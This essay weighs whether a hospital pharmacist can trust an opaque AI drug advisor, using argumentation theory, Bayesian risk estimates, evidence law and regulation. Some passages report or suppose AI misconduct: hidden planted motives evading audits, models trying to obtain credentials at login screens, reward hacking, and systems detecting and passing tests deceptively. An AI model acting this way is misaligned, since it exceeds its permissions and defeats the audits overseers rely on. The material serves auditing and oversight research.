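Researchers can measure how good an audit is by planting a hidden aim in a model and seeing whether auditors find it. In Anthropic's experiment with the chocolate-loving version of Claude Haiku 3.5, auditors succeeded if they identified the one motivation behind all its habits. Auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the tool that translates internal activity into text, and less than 3% of the time with other tools for reading internals.

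That is a large improvement, but it leaves most hidden motives undiscovered. Suppose a hospital thinks an advisor has a 10% chance of having a hidden motive. If an audit would find such a motive 14% of the time and never raises a false alarm, an audit that finds nothing lowers the chance only to about 8.7%.

Testers can miss a planted behavior even when they know what to look for. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing methods on models with hidden behaviors. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models, and only seven showed their documented behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. The paper's method, which uncovers hidden behaviors by retraining a limited number of a model's parameters, then worked on all seven. The other six may have had weaker behaviors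 or needed different prompts, so the perfect result applies only to the clearest cases. A hospital could use the method only if the vendor gave it the model's parameters.

Planted aims may also differ from those that arise by accident. They usefully give auditors a known answer to check against, but finding them doesn't show how well a developer would find accidental ones. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught several recent incidents involving its models. It adds that some behaviors are too rare to characterize well with any feasible number of investigations.

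### Whether people are any easier to trust

Hospitals employ pharmacists without proof of their honesty, even though a dishonest pharmacist can also behave perfectly during an inspection. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands such proof for an AI. But people have other reasons to trust a colleague, and these apply to an AI to varying degrees.

A colleague who lies about a drug interaction can lose his license and his income. An AI advisor has no license or income, but its developer can lose money and its reputation. That gives the developer a reason to test the system carefully, but testing won't reveal dishonesty that the developer doesn't know how to detect.

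Reputation carries over better to AI systems, at least in principle. A colleague builds a reputation over years among people who see him when he isn't expecting scrutiny. Thousands of people may use the same version of an AI system in a week, so evidence of dishonesty could accumulate far faster than it does about any person. But that will happen only if users notice false answers and report them somewhere, and reputation has to be established again for each new version.

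Shared motives carry over least well from people to AI systems. The pharmacist has a good idea of why a colleague might lie, because she knows about debt, embarrassment and wanting to go home. An AI system's tendencies come from its training, sometimes in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic discovered that some of Mythos 5.1's training tasks had accidentally rewarded guessing login details. When researchers gave the company's models other tasks that began at a login screen, but no password, every model tried to obtain credentials in every run. The company has removed the tasks at fault from future training. Most pharmacists who found a patient's record locked would ask someone for access. A hospital relies on hundreds of such habits without listing them, but it can't assume that an AI system shares them.

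The ease of testing an AI system makes up for some of this, but mainly where the system doesn't hide its failures.

### Asking the system whether it is honest

The easiest test is to ask the advisor whether it tells the truth. An honest advisor and a competent liar would both say yes, so the reply does almost nothing to distinguish them. To treat it as evidence of honesty, the pharmacist would have to assume that the advisor reports honestly on itself, which is what the test is meant to establish. A detailed reply has the same problem.

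The difficulty also applies to what systems report about their own states. When Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances, the model often made the sensible remark that it might answer positively only because of its training, but that remark was also a product of training.

Anthropic also gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, access to internal discussions and asked it to review a draft of the company's assessment of Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 called the draft "accurate and unusually candid". This praise is weak evidence that Claude models are honest, because it comes from a Claude model. Its specific criticisms, such as that the draft left out some known gaps in the tests, were more useful because staff could check them against the company's records. A system's statements about itself are worth checking where possible, but the evidence comes from the check.

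### What access to the internals adds

If dishonesty is a mismatch between what a system says and what it represents internally, the obvious way to test for it is to examine the system's internals. The developer can do this, with tools that are improving, but the pharmacist can't.

The tool in Anthropic's audits, a natural language autoencoder, uses two extra copies of the model. One turns a piece of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a short text. The other tries to rebuild the numbers from the text alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the text has to contain information about the activity.

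Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that nothing in this procedure directly rewards the text for being faithful. They nevertheless found that the texts became more informative over training. The texts can still be wrong. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the material the model was reading. A researcher can catch that kind of mistake by checking the original, but has no original to check when the text describes the model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes instead of trusting single statements, and tries to confirm those themes by other methods.

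Simpler detectors look for one pattern at a time. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. It also describes detectors that pick up this signal in real time. Goodfire sells tools for reading models' internals, so a buyer has reason to want someone else to replicate the result.

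Lindsey cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that read internal activity directly. But in May 2026 Anthropic described its autoencoder as too expensive to run on every part of a long transcript or to use for large-scale monitoring during training, though the company was working to make it cheaper and more reliable.

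Even a good monitor would raise mostly false alarms if lies were rare. Suppose an advisor lies in one answer in 10,000, and a monitor catches 90% of lies but flags 1% of honest answers. In a million answers, it would catch 90 lies, miss 10, and flag about 10,000 honest answers, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. A hospital whose vendor advertises such a monitor should ask how many planted lies the monitor caught, how often it raised false alarms, and who reads the answers it flags.

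## Who has to answer the questions: users, developers, courts and regulators

Even careful testing of the advisor cannot give the pharmacist all the answers she needs, because other people have some of them. The vendor knows what the advisor's hidden instructions say, and the developer knows which tests it ran and how the system did. If they do not answer her questions, the effect depends on who has the burden of proof. An unanswered question defeats the argument for relying on the advisor if the vendor has the burden, but if the pharmacist has it, the argument stands until she finds evidence against it.

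### When a bare question is enough

In 2001 Chris Reed, who studies argumentation and computing, asked Walton whether critical questions could appear as statements in an argument diagram. Walton recalls replying that he couldn't see how. Some questions defeat an argument as soon as someone asks them, while others have no effect until the critic backs them with evidence.

Neither type of question can serve as the model for all six. If the person defending an argument had to answer every question or lose, a critic who knew nothing could block any argument by continuing to ask questions. But requiring the critic to support every question with evidence would prevent anyone without access to the facts from challenging a weak argument. Godden and Walton (2006), in *Argument from Expert Opinion as Legal Evidence*, accepted the first risk and held that a critic never needs evidence to ask a question.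 A year later, Walton made exceptions for the trustworthiness and consistency questions, since a critic who alleges bias or dishonesty "surely has to produce some evidence".

In Carneades, a program for evaluating arguments, Walton and the computer scientist Thomas Gordon assigned the burden of proof separately for each critical question. The program divides an argument's premises into three kinds. The defender has to establish the ordinary premises. An assumption holds until somebody questions it, and then the defender has to support it. The critic has to produce evidence for an exception before it can defeat the argument.

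| Walton's question | How Carneades treats it | Who must bring evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Ordinary premise | The defender |
| Field | Ordinary premise | The defender |
| Opinion | Ordinary premise | The defender |
| Backup evidence | Assumption | The defender, once someone asks |
| Trustworthiness | Exception | The critic |
| Consistency | Exception | The critic |

Walton illustrates this with two experts, Bob and Bill, who contradict each other and both give evidence, so their arguments cancel out. A critic then says Bill is untrustworthy. The accusation alone changes nothing, but when the critic adds that Bill has lied in the past, Bill's argument fails and Bob's prevails.

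Carneades also needs a standard of proof. Suppose the case for releasing a drug has a weight of 0.7 and the case against it 0.5. Under "preponderance of the evidence", the stronger case wins. The "clear and convincing" standard also requires the winning case to reach a minimum weight and lead by a minimum margin. If that margin is 0.3, the lead of 0.2 is too small and the pharmacist would have to hold the drug back. A hospital should decide how strong the evidence must be as well as who has to supply it.

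### Why the usual rule favors the vendor

Critics of a human expert can reasonably be asked to prove that the expert is untrustworthy, because most professionals are honest and a critic can talk to former colleagues or look for payments and past lies. With an opaque advisor, the vendor defends the system and the pharmacist has to challenge it with far less to go on. From outside, a consistent lie looks like an ordinary error. Even with tools for reading the model's internals, auditors without access to the training data usually missed the motive Anthropic had planted in the chocolate-loving version of Claude Haiku 3.5. If the pharmacist has to prove dishonesty, the vendor will nearly always win, whether or not the system is honest.

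Putting the whole burden of proof on the vendor doesn't work either. Nobody can yet prove that such a system is honest, so honest systems would fail that requirement along with dishonest ones.

Lawyers distinguish the burden of persuasion, the duty to convince, from the burden of producing evidence. Walton says the burdens in Carneades are more like the second. This suggests that an AI vendor should have to produce its evidence about the system's honesty, such as test results, incident reports and the hidden instructions, but should not have to prove that the system never lies. If the vendor refuses, the trustworthiness question stays open and counts against the advisor. The consistency question can stay with the pharmacist, because she can consult other sources about as easily as the vendor can.

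### How courts test experts

American courts already place most of this burden on the side that offers an expert. An expert witness may give opinions that an ordinary witness may not, so a judge first decides whether the jury should hear them. In 1923 a court excluded the results of an early lie detector because the theory behind it had not won "general acceptance" in its field. The Supreme Court replaced that test in 1993 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. Expert testimony now has to be relevant and reliable, and the Court suggested four things for judges to consider:

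- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has
- its known or potential error rate
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- how widely the relevant scientists accept it

These are guidelines, and a judge may use others. The side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the requirements. The other side can raise a doubt without presenting evidence.

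Godden and Walton argue that such criteria work as critical questions. They match peer review with their sub-question about an expert's publications, general acceptance with the consistency question, and testability with the backup evidence question. They match error rate with nothing, which is a serious gap in a list for judging experts and a worse one for judging AI, because error rate is what an outsider can measure best.

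In 1999 the Supreme Court extended the *Daubert* approach to experts who rely on skill or experience. Its example was a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odors at a sniff. A judge can check whether she identifies the odors correctly even if she doesn't know how she does it, which suggests that a court could test an opaque advisor the same way. However, the official note to a 2000 amendment says that a witness relying mainly on experience must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion, and an opaque advisor can't credibly do this.

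Once the judge admits the testimony, the other side can cross-examine the expert in front of the jury. The judge's earlier check still matters, because jurors may not think of the questions themselves. In *When expert opinion evidence goes wrong*, Walton (2019) analyzed a murder trial and its appeal and concluded that a jury faced with conflicting experts can easily accept a conclusion before considering the critical questions.

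### Proposed Rule 707

The federal rule on expert testimony, Rule 702, applies when an expert witness relies on AI. It doesn't clearly apply when AI output reaches the court without an expert, as when the person reporting a facial recognition match only ran the software. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) presents an example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, in which a police officer testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. According to Bellin, no rule squarely prevents this.

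Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that in May 2025 the committee that drafts federal evidence rules voted 8–1 to publish a proposed Rule 707 for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the published version applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, but exempted simple scientific instruments.

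The committee revised the draft in May 2026. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the new text, which covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything machine-generated. The side offering AI output would have to establish that it:

1. will help the judge or jury
2. rests on sufficient facts or data
3. comes from reliable principles and methods
4. applies them reliably to the case

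This would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The other side would also be entitled to reasonable notice.

Under a note to the draft, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that its reliability is unproven. The side offering the result may overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. This approach seems right, but it would not help the hospital's advisor much, because missing 9 of 50 dangerous pairs is hardly a low error rate.

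The American Bar Association called the proposal redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), a witness reported searching for cases in which someone offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert and finding none by January 2026. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that AI evidence without experts is already a problem, especially in criminal cases. Both claims could be true, because the witness searched for cases involving generative AI, which does not include facial recognition.

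The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) warned that the published text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth on a similar concern, that the rule would let in AI evidence without a human expert. She pointed out that "the status quo already allows this".

A harder problem arises after the judge admits the evidence. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine. The revised draft doesn't solve this, because the expert who satisfies the judge need not appear before the jury. Its note suggests challenging the output with contrary data or with inconsistent answers the system gave earlier. Someone who had asked the advisor the same question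 20 times, as the pharmacist did, could supply those answers.

Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. The rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. Some AI statements would still be admissible, as some human hearsay is. The committee doubts that the hearsay rule suits AI, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

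Rule 707 is not in force. In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment yet, and scheduled a symposium for October to hear from specialists. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was then more than three years from taking effect. By October, Bellin was saying that the published proposal had not survived public comment. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project.

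Under the same committee's draft rule on deepfakes, someone who claims that a recording is an AI fabrication must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The side offering the recording must then show that it is more likely than not genuine.

A hospital could use a similar rule for the trustworthiness question. Suppose the pharmacist swaps the manufacturers' names in 40 questions about equivalent drugs, and in 12 of them the advisor changes its recommendation to stay with the same manufacturer. That is enough to require the vendor to explain the recommendations and show its contracts, though it doesn't prove that anyone paid for them. The rule works only for faults that leave some trace in the answers. If a system lies consistently, the pharmacist would find no such evidence, so the vendor should have to produce its honesty tests even when she has found nothing.

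### Medical software and the European Union

American medical law divides the work of checking advisory software between clinicians and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a 2016 statute, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, so its maker avoids FDA review. One condition is that clinicians can "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. If they can't, the software is a device, and its maker has to answer to the FDA.

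The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. It recommends that makers describe in plain language the software's purpose, the patients it covers, the data and methods behind it, and how well it performed in validation. It also recommends that the software flag missing patient information. Software for urgent decisions is likely to fail the condition that clinicians be able to review the basis for its recommendations, because they won't have time.

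A screen that shows only "safe" would fail too. Adding references would be enough if "basis" means evidence for the recommendation, since the pharmacist can read the studies. But if it means whatever produced the answer, no opaque advisor can meet the condition. The guidance calls for information about methods and data in general, which falls between the two, so a vendor could meet much of it with good documentation even if nobody knew why the advisor had called this particular pair of drugs safe. Whether software is a device depends on what its maker intends it for, so a pharmacist who asks a general-purpose chatbot about drugs may have neither a reviewable basis nor a regulator's assessment.

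Under Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, a company that supplies a high-risk system (the provider) must give instructions to the organizations that use it (the deployers). The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and any changes the provider has planned. Where appropriate, they must also include how well the system performs for particular groups of people. They do not have to include the model's parameters.

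The duty was to apply from August 2026 to most high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A European hospital that wants the information sooner will have to rely on other law or write the duty into its contract. It should also make sure the instructions reach its pharmacists, because the Act requires the provider to inform the hospital, not each member of staff.

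### Evaluators who see more than they can publish

An outside evaluator can look at material a developer won't show the public. Suppose an evaluator studies the hospital's advisor using the developer's internal data and concludes that the advisor is reliable on rare drug pairs. Before the report comes out, the developer removes most of the evidence the evaluator found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

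That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves readers with another argument from expert opinion. They have the evaluator's conclusion and only part of its evidence, so they have to ask how competent and independent the evaluator is. Criticism of the developer elsewhere in the report would be encouraging, because an evaluator that only wanted to please the developer would be less likely to include it. Readers still couldn't check whether the missing evidence supports the conclusion, and the developer would have decided what to remove from a report about itself.

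A hospital that receives a redacted report on its advisor should ask the evaluator what kinds of evidence are missing, whether the public version fairly represents the full report, and who had the final say on the text. It should ask the evaluator directly because the vendor has an interest in the answers.

It should also ask how many evaluations the vendor commissioned, because a pass is weaker evidence if the vendor publishes only the best of several results. Suppose an audit always passes a sound advisor and passes a faulty one 40% of the time. A single pass is then 2.5 times as likely for a sound advisor as for a faulty one. But if the vendor commissions three independent audits and publishes only the best, a faulty advisor has a 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, chance of at least one pass, so a published pass is only about 1.3 times as likely for a sound advisor.

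### What a developer can disclose without opening the model

Much of what the pharmacist lacks is ordinary business information. A developer, or a vendor with the developer's help, can supply all of the following without revealing the system's parameters:

- Test results for each field, as counts of right and wrong answers, with the version, the wording and the source of the correct answers. For drug interactions, the missed dangerous pairs need their own count.
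- A dated version history that covers changes to the model, the hidden instructions and the tools, and lists test questions that an update turned from right to wrong.
- Known failures, including those that nobody has fixed, with the kinds of question that trigger them.
- Financial interests, such as payments from drug manufacturers, and who paid for each test.
- The hidden instructions and settings, under a confidentiality agreement if the vendor fears copying or attacks.
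- Every outside evaluation, with its terms and a description of anything withheld.
- What records the system keeps, for how long, and whether someone can reproduce an old answer from them.

The note to draft Rule 707 has a similar checklist. According to Furman, it includes whether the system was validated in circumstances like those of the case, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators have access to the system, for example through research licenses. A hospital could grant or demand such access in its contract without waiting for the rule.

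Disclosure can penalize candid vendors. If one vendor lists 30 known failures and its rival lists none, the rival's product looks safer, though the rival may not have looked for any. The hospital should send every bidder the same questions and treat a blank as an unanswered question. It should also ask how each bidder searched for failures, because an empty list after 10,000 test questions means much more than an empty list after 50.

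The hospital can check some of the answers itself. Suppose a vendor reports 95% accuracy on rare drug pairs, and the hospital tests the advisor on 50 new pairs of the same kind and difficulty. If the advisor gets only 40 right, the vendor's figure is very hard to believe, because a system with 95% accuracy would do that badly less than once in 5,000 such tests. The vendor should then have to explain the difference before anyone relies on its other disclosures.

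## Deciding whether to defer when some questions have no answer

The pharmacist will have open questions even if the vendor hides nothing. Outside tests can't settle whether the advisor is honest, because a dishonest system that can detect tests may pass them all. She still has to release the drug or hold it back. To decide how much an open question should count against the advisor, she first needs to know how much weight to give an authority's word when nothing seems wrong. Philosophers disagree about that.

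### Two views of an authority's word

On the preemption view, which the philosopher Linda Zagzebski adapted from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, an authority's verdict replaces one's own reasons. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, quotes her thesis that an authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". We still know the replaced reasons, but we don't weigh them. For example, a driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without weighing her hurry against the risk of a fine. On the rival total evidence view, the authority's verdict is one piece of evidence, perhaps a very strong one, and we weigh it together with everything else we know.

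The main case for preemption is Raz's track-record argument, which Lackey (2018) describes and then criticizes in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Suppose the pharmacist forms her own view of each drug pair and then gives the advisor's answer extra weight because the advisor has the better record. She makes mistakes only as often as the advisor does when the extra weight leads her to adopt its answer, but she gains nothing from its better record when she keeps her own. So she would do best to follow the advisor every time.

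Suppose she is right about 80% of rare pairs, the advisor is right about 94%, and their errors are independent. On 200 pairs they would disagree about 47 times, and she would be right in about ten of those cases. If she overrode the advisor in some of them without being able to tell when she was right, she would replace a right answer with a wrong one about four times in five.

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. People tend to guess green about 75% of the time, which makes them right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time.

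### Objections to preemption

Raz's argument assumes that there is "no other relevant information available". This is true of the flashing light, since nobody watching it knows anything about the next flash, but it is often false of a pharmacist, who has met the patient and may know something relevant.

Lackey objects that preemption can't explain how anyone recognizes an absurd instruction. Zagzebski replies that if a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, the instruction may show that the doctor is not an authority. But Lackey's objection seems right, because the patient can see that the instruction is absurd only by comparing it with other things she knows, which is weighing evidence.

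According to Jäger's chapter, Thomas Grundmann, who defends preemption, replies that a layperson can check an authority from outside its field by noticing that other authorities disagree, that the authority has made a logical mistake, or that its claim conflicts with another discipline. These checks are useful, but if an advisor says only "safe" about a dangerous pair of drugs, its answer contains no logical mistake and may not conflict with anything the pharmacist has read.

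Lackey adds that even if people should always follow an authority, they need not discard their own reasons. They could treat the authority's word as evidence so strong that it always outweighs them, and they would be right just as often. She also thinks other policies would do better than always following, such as following the authority except when one knows it is wrong, or except when one is certain it is. The first policy can't do worse than always following, but people can apply it only if they can tell knowledge from mere confidence. The second does better only if people who feel certain are usually right.

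Jäger points out that authorities don't know everything. As a trainee pilot, the philosopher Józef Bocheński planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet on a different route, without giving a reason. Bocheński followed the instruction, but he couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered the reasons behind his plan. An AI advisor may likewise have extensive information about drugs but only what the pharmacist typed about this patient.

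Preemption also has an odd result when the authority agrees with us. Suppose the pharmacist already has a good reason to think a pair of drugs is safe, and the advisor then says "safe". Under preemption, she should stop relying on her own reason. Katherine Dormandy argues, in Jäger's summary, that the two reasons together often support the conclusion better than the advisor's word alone. Defenders of preemption reply that this counts the same reason twice if the authority has already used it. With an AI advisor, whether the pharmacist's reason adds support depends on where it came from. If she relied on a public interaction table, the advisor may have learned its answer from the same table, in which case their agreement adds little. But the advisor can't have used this morning's blood test unless someone entered it.

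Lackey concludes that we should treat experts as advisors and judge them partly on how clearly they explain things, how well they listen and how open-minded they are. That may be reasonable for a hospital's ethics consultant, but it is a poor way to choose an AI, because an AI's fluency doesn't indicate that it is accurate.

The two views lead to the same decision when the pharmacist has no opinion of her own and the advisor has an excellent record, and to different decisions only when she has something to add.

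### Lange's conditions for deferring to AI

Lange argues that the objections to preemption are stronger for AI. A system with a good record can look infallible, so users may assume that it has already considered whatever they know, and it shows no hesitation that might warn them. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained verdict is also left with no medical reasons. But asking the same question 20 times can reveal uncertainty that a single answer hides, which weakens the point about hesitation.

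Lange's alternative is to defer by default to a system with an established advantage, but to withhold or revisit deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system.
- Evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

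This checklist is sensible and covers much the same ground as Walton's questions. Lange calls it a total evidence view, but it works like preemption with exceptions, because a user who finds none of the four problems defers. It also sets no threshold for how serious a problem must be to justify withholding deference. The hospital's advisor passed 18% of dangerous pairs as safe, which is a recurring error, yet a "safe" verdict from it still lowered the risk that a pair was dangerous from 25% to 5.8%. If any recurring error were enough to withhold deference, no real system would qualify. Lange does think few current systems meet the standard, and names narrow medical imaging tools as coming close.

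The condition about independent reasons is the easiest to act on, because Lange suggests giving the system the missing information and asking again. The pharmacist can state the patient's kidney function in a new conversation and see whether the answer changes. She should not say what she thinks follows from it, to avoid inviting agreement.

### How well people know when to override

When the pharmacist and the advisor disagree about whether a pair is safe, exactly one of them is right. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding the advisor helps only if she is right more than half the times she does it. An advisor with 94% accuracy is right about 16 times as often as it is wrong. So whatever prompts her to override it must be more than about 16 times as likely to arise when the advisor is wrong as when it is right, which is true of few hunches.

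In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) studied a much weaker advisor. They asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable and gave them AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, but it had been right in about two-thirds of those. They overrode about 39% of wrong advice and 28% of right advice, so an override was only 1.4 times as likely when the advice was wrong. With a 75% accurate advisor, it must be more than three times as likely for overriding to improve accuracy. Participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the advice, but they were right only 62% to 67% of the time, depending on what the screen showed.

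Showing participants more information didn't solve the problem. The AI had assessed each car's photographs and specifications separately, and participants who saw both assessments followed right advice more often than those who didn't (74.7% of the time, compared with 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8%, compared with 41.9%). Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement between the two assessments did not indicate whether the advice was right, but participants found it persuasive anyway. Written explanations also made people follow right advice more often, without a detectable improvement in catching errors.

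Participants in this experiment received a fixed fee, so they had little reason to try hard. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that paying people for accuracy made them override AI advice more often and answer more accurately. Seeing AI advice also made people less willing to say that they didn't know, and the payments didn't fully undo that effect. This matters to the pharmacist because "I don't know" is often the right response to an open question, and it would lead her to hold the drug back.

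Professionals with real responsibility don't necessarily do better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's advice on whom to release before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. NBER's 2024 summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, reports that misconduct among released defendants was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if judges had released the same number on the algorithm's advice.

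The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had similar experience to the rest, but they paid more attention to relevant facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as drug problems and whether a defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges, unlike the better ones, released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a violent felony. These findings support Lange's condition about independent reasons, provided the user can name the reason.

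There may also be little room to improve on the AI's answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions ranging from general knowledge to detecting deception. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions. Choosing between the two answers by their stated confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%, because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the questions where the AI was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when its suggestions were right, but did not help significantly when they were wrong.

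A hospital can therefore let its pharmacists override the advisor, but ask them to write down what fact they think it lacked. It can also record their verdicts before they see the advisor's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgments is more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. After a year, the hospital can check which overrides were right. If a pharmacist was right in 12 of 40, her overrides are making decisions worse.

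### Turning the questions into probabilities

Under Walton's rule, an unanswered question suspends the whole argument, whereas in a Bayesian treatment it can weaken the argument by degrees. By Bayes's rule, the odds of a claim after some evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. In the hospital's test, the odds that a pair was safe were 3 to 1 before the advisor's answer. The advisor labels 98% of safe pairs and 18% of unsafe ones "safe", a likelihood ratio of about 5.4. A "safe" label therefore raises the odds to about 16.3 to 1, which corresponds to the 5.8% risk that the pair is unsafe.

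*The appeal to expert opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) rebuilt Walton's scheme as a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked factors with probabilities attached. In this network, how strongly an expert's word supports a claim depends on their expertise and trustworthiness, either of which can be uncertain. Harris and colleagues report that, in two experiments, the model broadly predicted how convincing people found such arguments. This shows that people reason roughly this way, but not that they start from the right probabilities. *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme* (2022) therefore uses research on what makes experts reliable to rework the critical questions before putting them into a network.

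Each of Walton's questions affects a different part of the pharmacist's calculation. She uses the opinion question to establish which answer to use, and the expertise and field questions to get the 98% and the 18%. Another expert's view or a study she has read changes the odds again, but by less if it shares the advisor's errors. The trustworthiness question is whether the advisor's test results describe what it is doing now.

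### Three policies for an open question

She could apply Walton's rule strictly and refuse to defer until the trustworthiness question has an answer. Nobody can yet show that an opaque advisor is honest, so she would not use one, however good its record. She would also have to stop consulting most of her colleagues, because she cannot show that they are honest either.

She could instead ignore the question and rely on the record alone. That is reasonable for a thermometer, which can't behave differently during a test. An AI advisor might, so by ignoring the question she would be assuming that the missing answer is favorable.

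The third policy is to represent the unanswered question as a probability. Let q be the chance that, on this occasion, the advisor would say "safe" whatever the truth, for a reason that its test results don't reflect. It might be dishonest, or an unannounced update might have broken it. Let s be the share of safe pairs that it calls "safe" when it works as it did in the tests, and let f be the share of unsafe pairs that it calls "safe" under the same condition.

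1. If the pair is safe, the advisor says "safe" with probability (1 − q)s + q.
2. If the pair is unsafe, it says "safe" with probability (1 − q)f + q.
3. Its answer therefore multiplies the odds of safety by ((1 − q)s + q) / ((1 − q)f + q).

The top of this fraction is at most 1 and the bottom is at least q, so the advisor's word can multiply the odds by at most 1/q. If q is 5%, the limit is 20, even for an advisor that has never made a mistake in a test.

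The table compares the risk that remains under each policy when every source consulted says "safe". The human is as accurate as the advisor and shares few of its errors.

| Who says "safe" | Refuse to count any AI | Ignore the question (q = 0) | Price it (q = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advisor | 25% | 5.8% | 7.0% |
| An advisor that makes no errors when it works as tested | 25% | 0% | 1.6% |
| The advisor and a second AI | 25% | 3.8% | 5.2% |
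| The advisor and a largely independent human | 5.8% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

The 5.2% figure is based on the assumption that any fault that makes the advisor say "safe" regardless of the facts would affect the second AI at the same time, as it might if both ran on the same model. A human colleague who judges independently would not share that fault, so the unanswered question matters much less when the colleague agrees.

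Including the doubt that tests can't remove in the estimated risk of deferring makes little difference for a mediocre advisor, whose ordinary errors already account for most of it. It matters more for an excellent advisor, because as developers reduce the ordinary errors, that doubt becomes most of the remaining risk.

The 5% for q is a judgment, because q covers whatever tests of the advisor would miss. The hospital can improve the guess by looking at past incidents, outside audits and any gap between the advisor's errors in tests and in everyday use, but one careful person could still reasonably choose 1% and another 10%. Choosing 50% because nobody knows would be a mistake, since it would mean that the advisor ignores the truth half the time. The risk after it says "safe" would then be about 17%.

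### When the risk is low enough

Whether a 1.8% risk is acceptable depends on the stakes. Suppose an alternative drug is certainly safe but slightly worse for the patient, a loss of 1 unit, while a harmful interaction would be a loss of 50. The expected loss from releasing the original drug is 50 times the risk, so she should release it only if the risk is below 2%.

The advisor fails this test both alone, at 5.8%, and with a second AI, at 3.8%. The advisor and a largely independent human pass at 1.6%, and still pass at 1.8% when q is 5%. They pass for any q up to about 9%, so she only needs to judge whether q could plausibly be higher than that, not find its exact value.

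Two other assumptions matter at least as much. If the colleague's errors had a correlation of 0.3 with the advisor's, the risk would be 2.6% even with q at zero, and she should choose the alternative. If only 5% of the pairs she asks about were unsafe, instead of 25%, the risk of relying on the advisor alone would be about 1.2% with q at 5%, and she could release the drug without asking anyone else.

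Consulting the colleague may also not be worth the delay. If he says "safe", the expected loss from releasing the drug is about 0.8 units, or 0.9 with q at 5%. That is at most 0.2 units less than the expected loss from the alternative. If delaying treatment to consult him would add a loss greater than that, she should use the alternative without consulting him.

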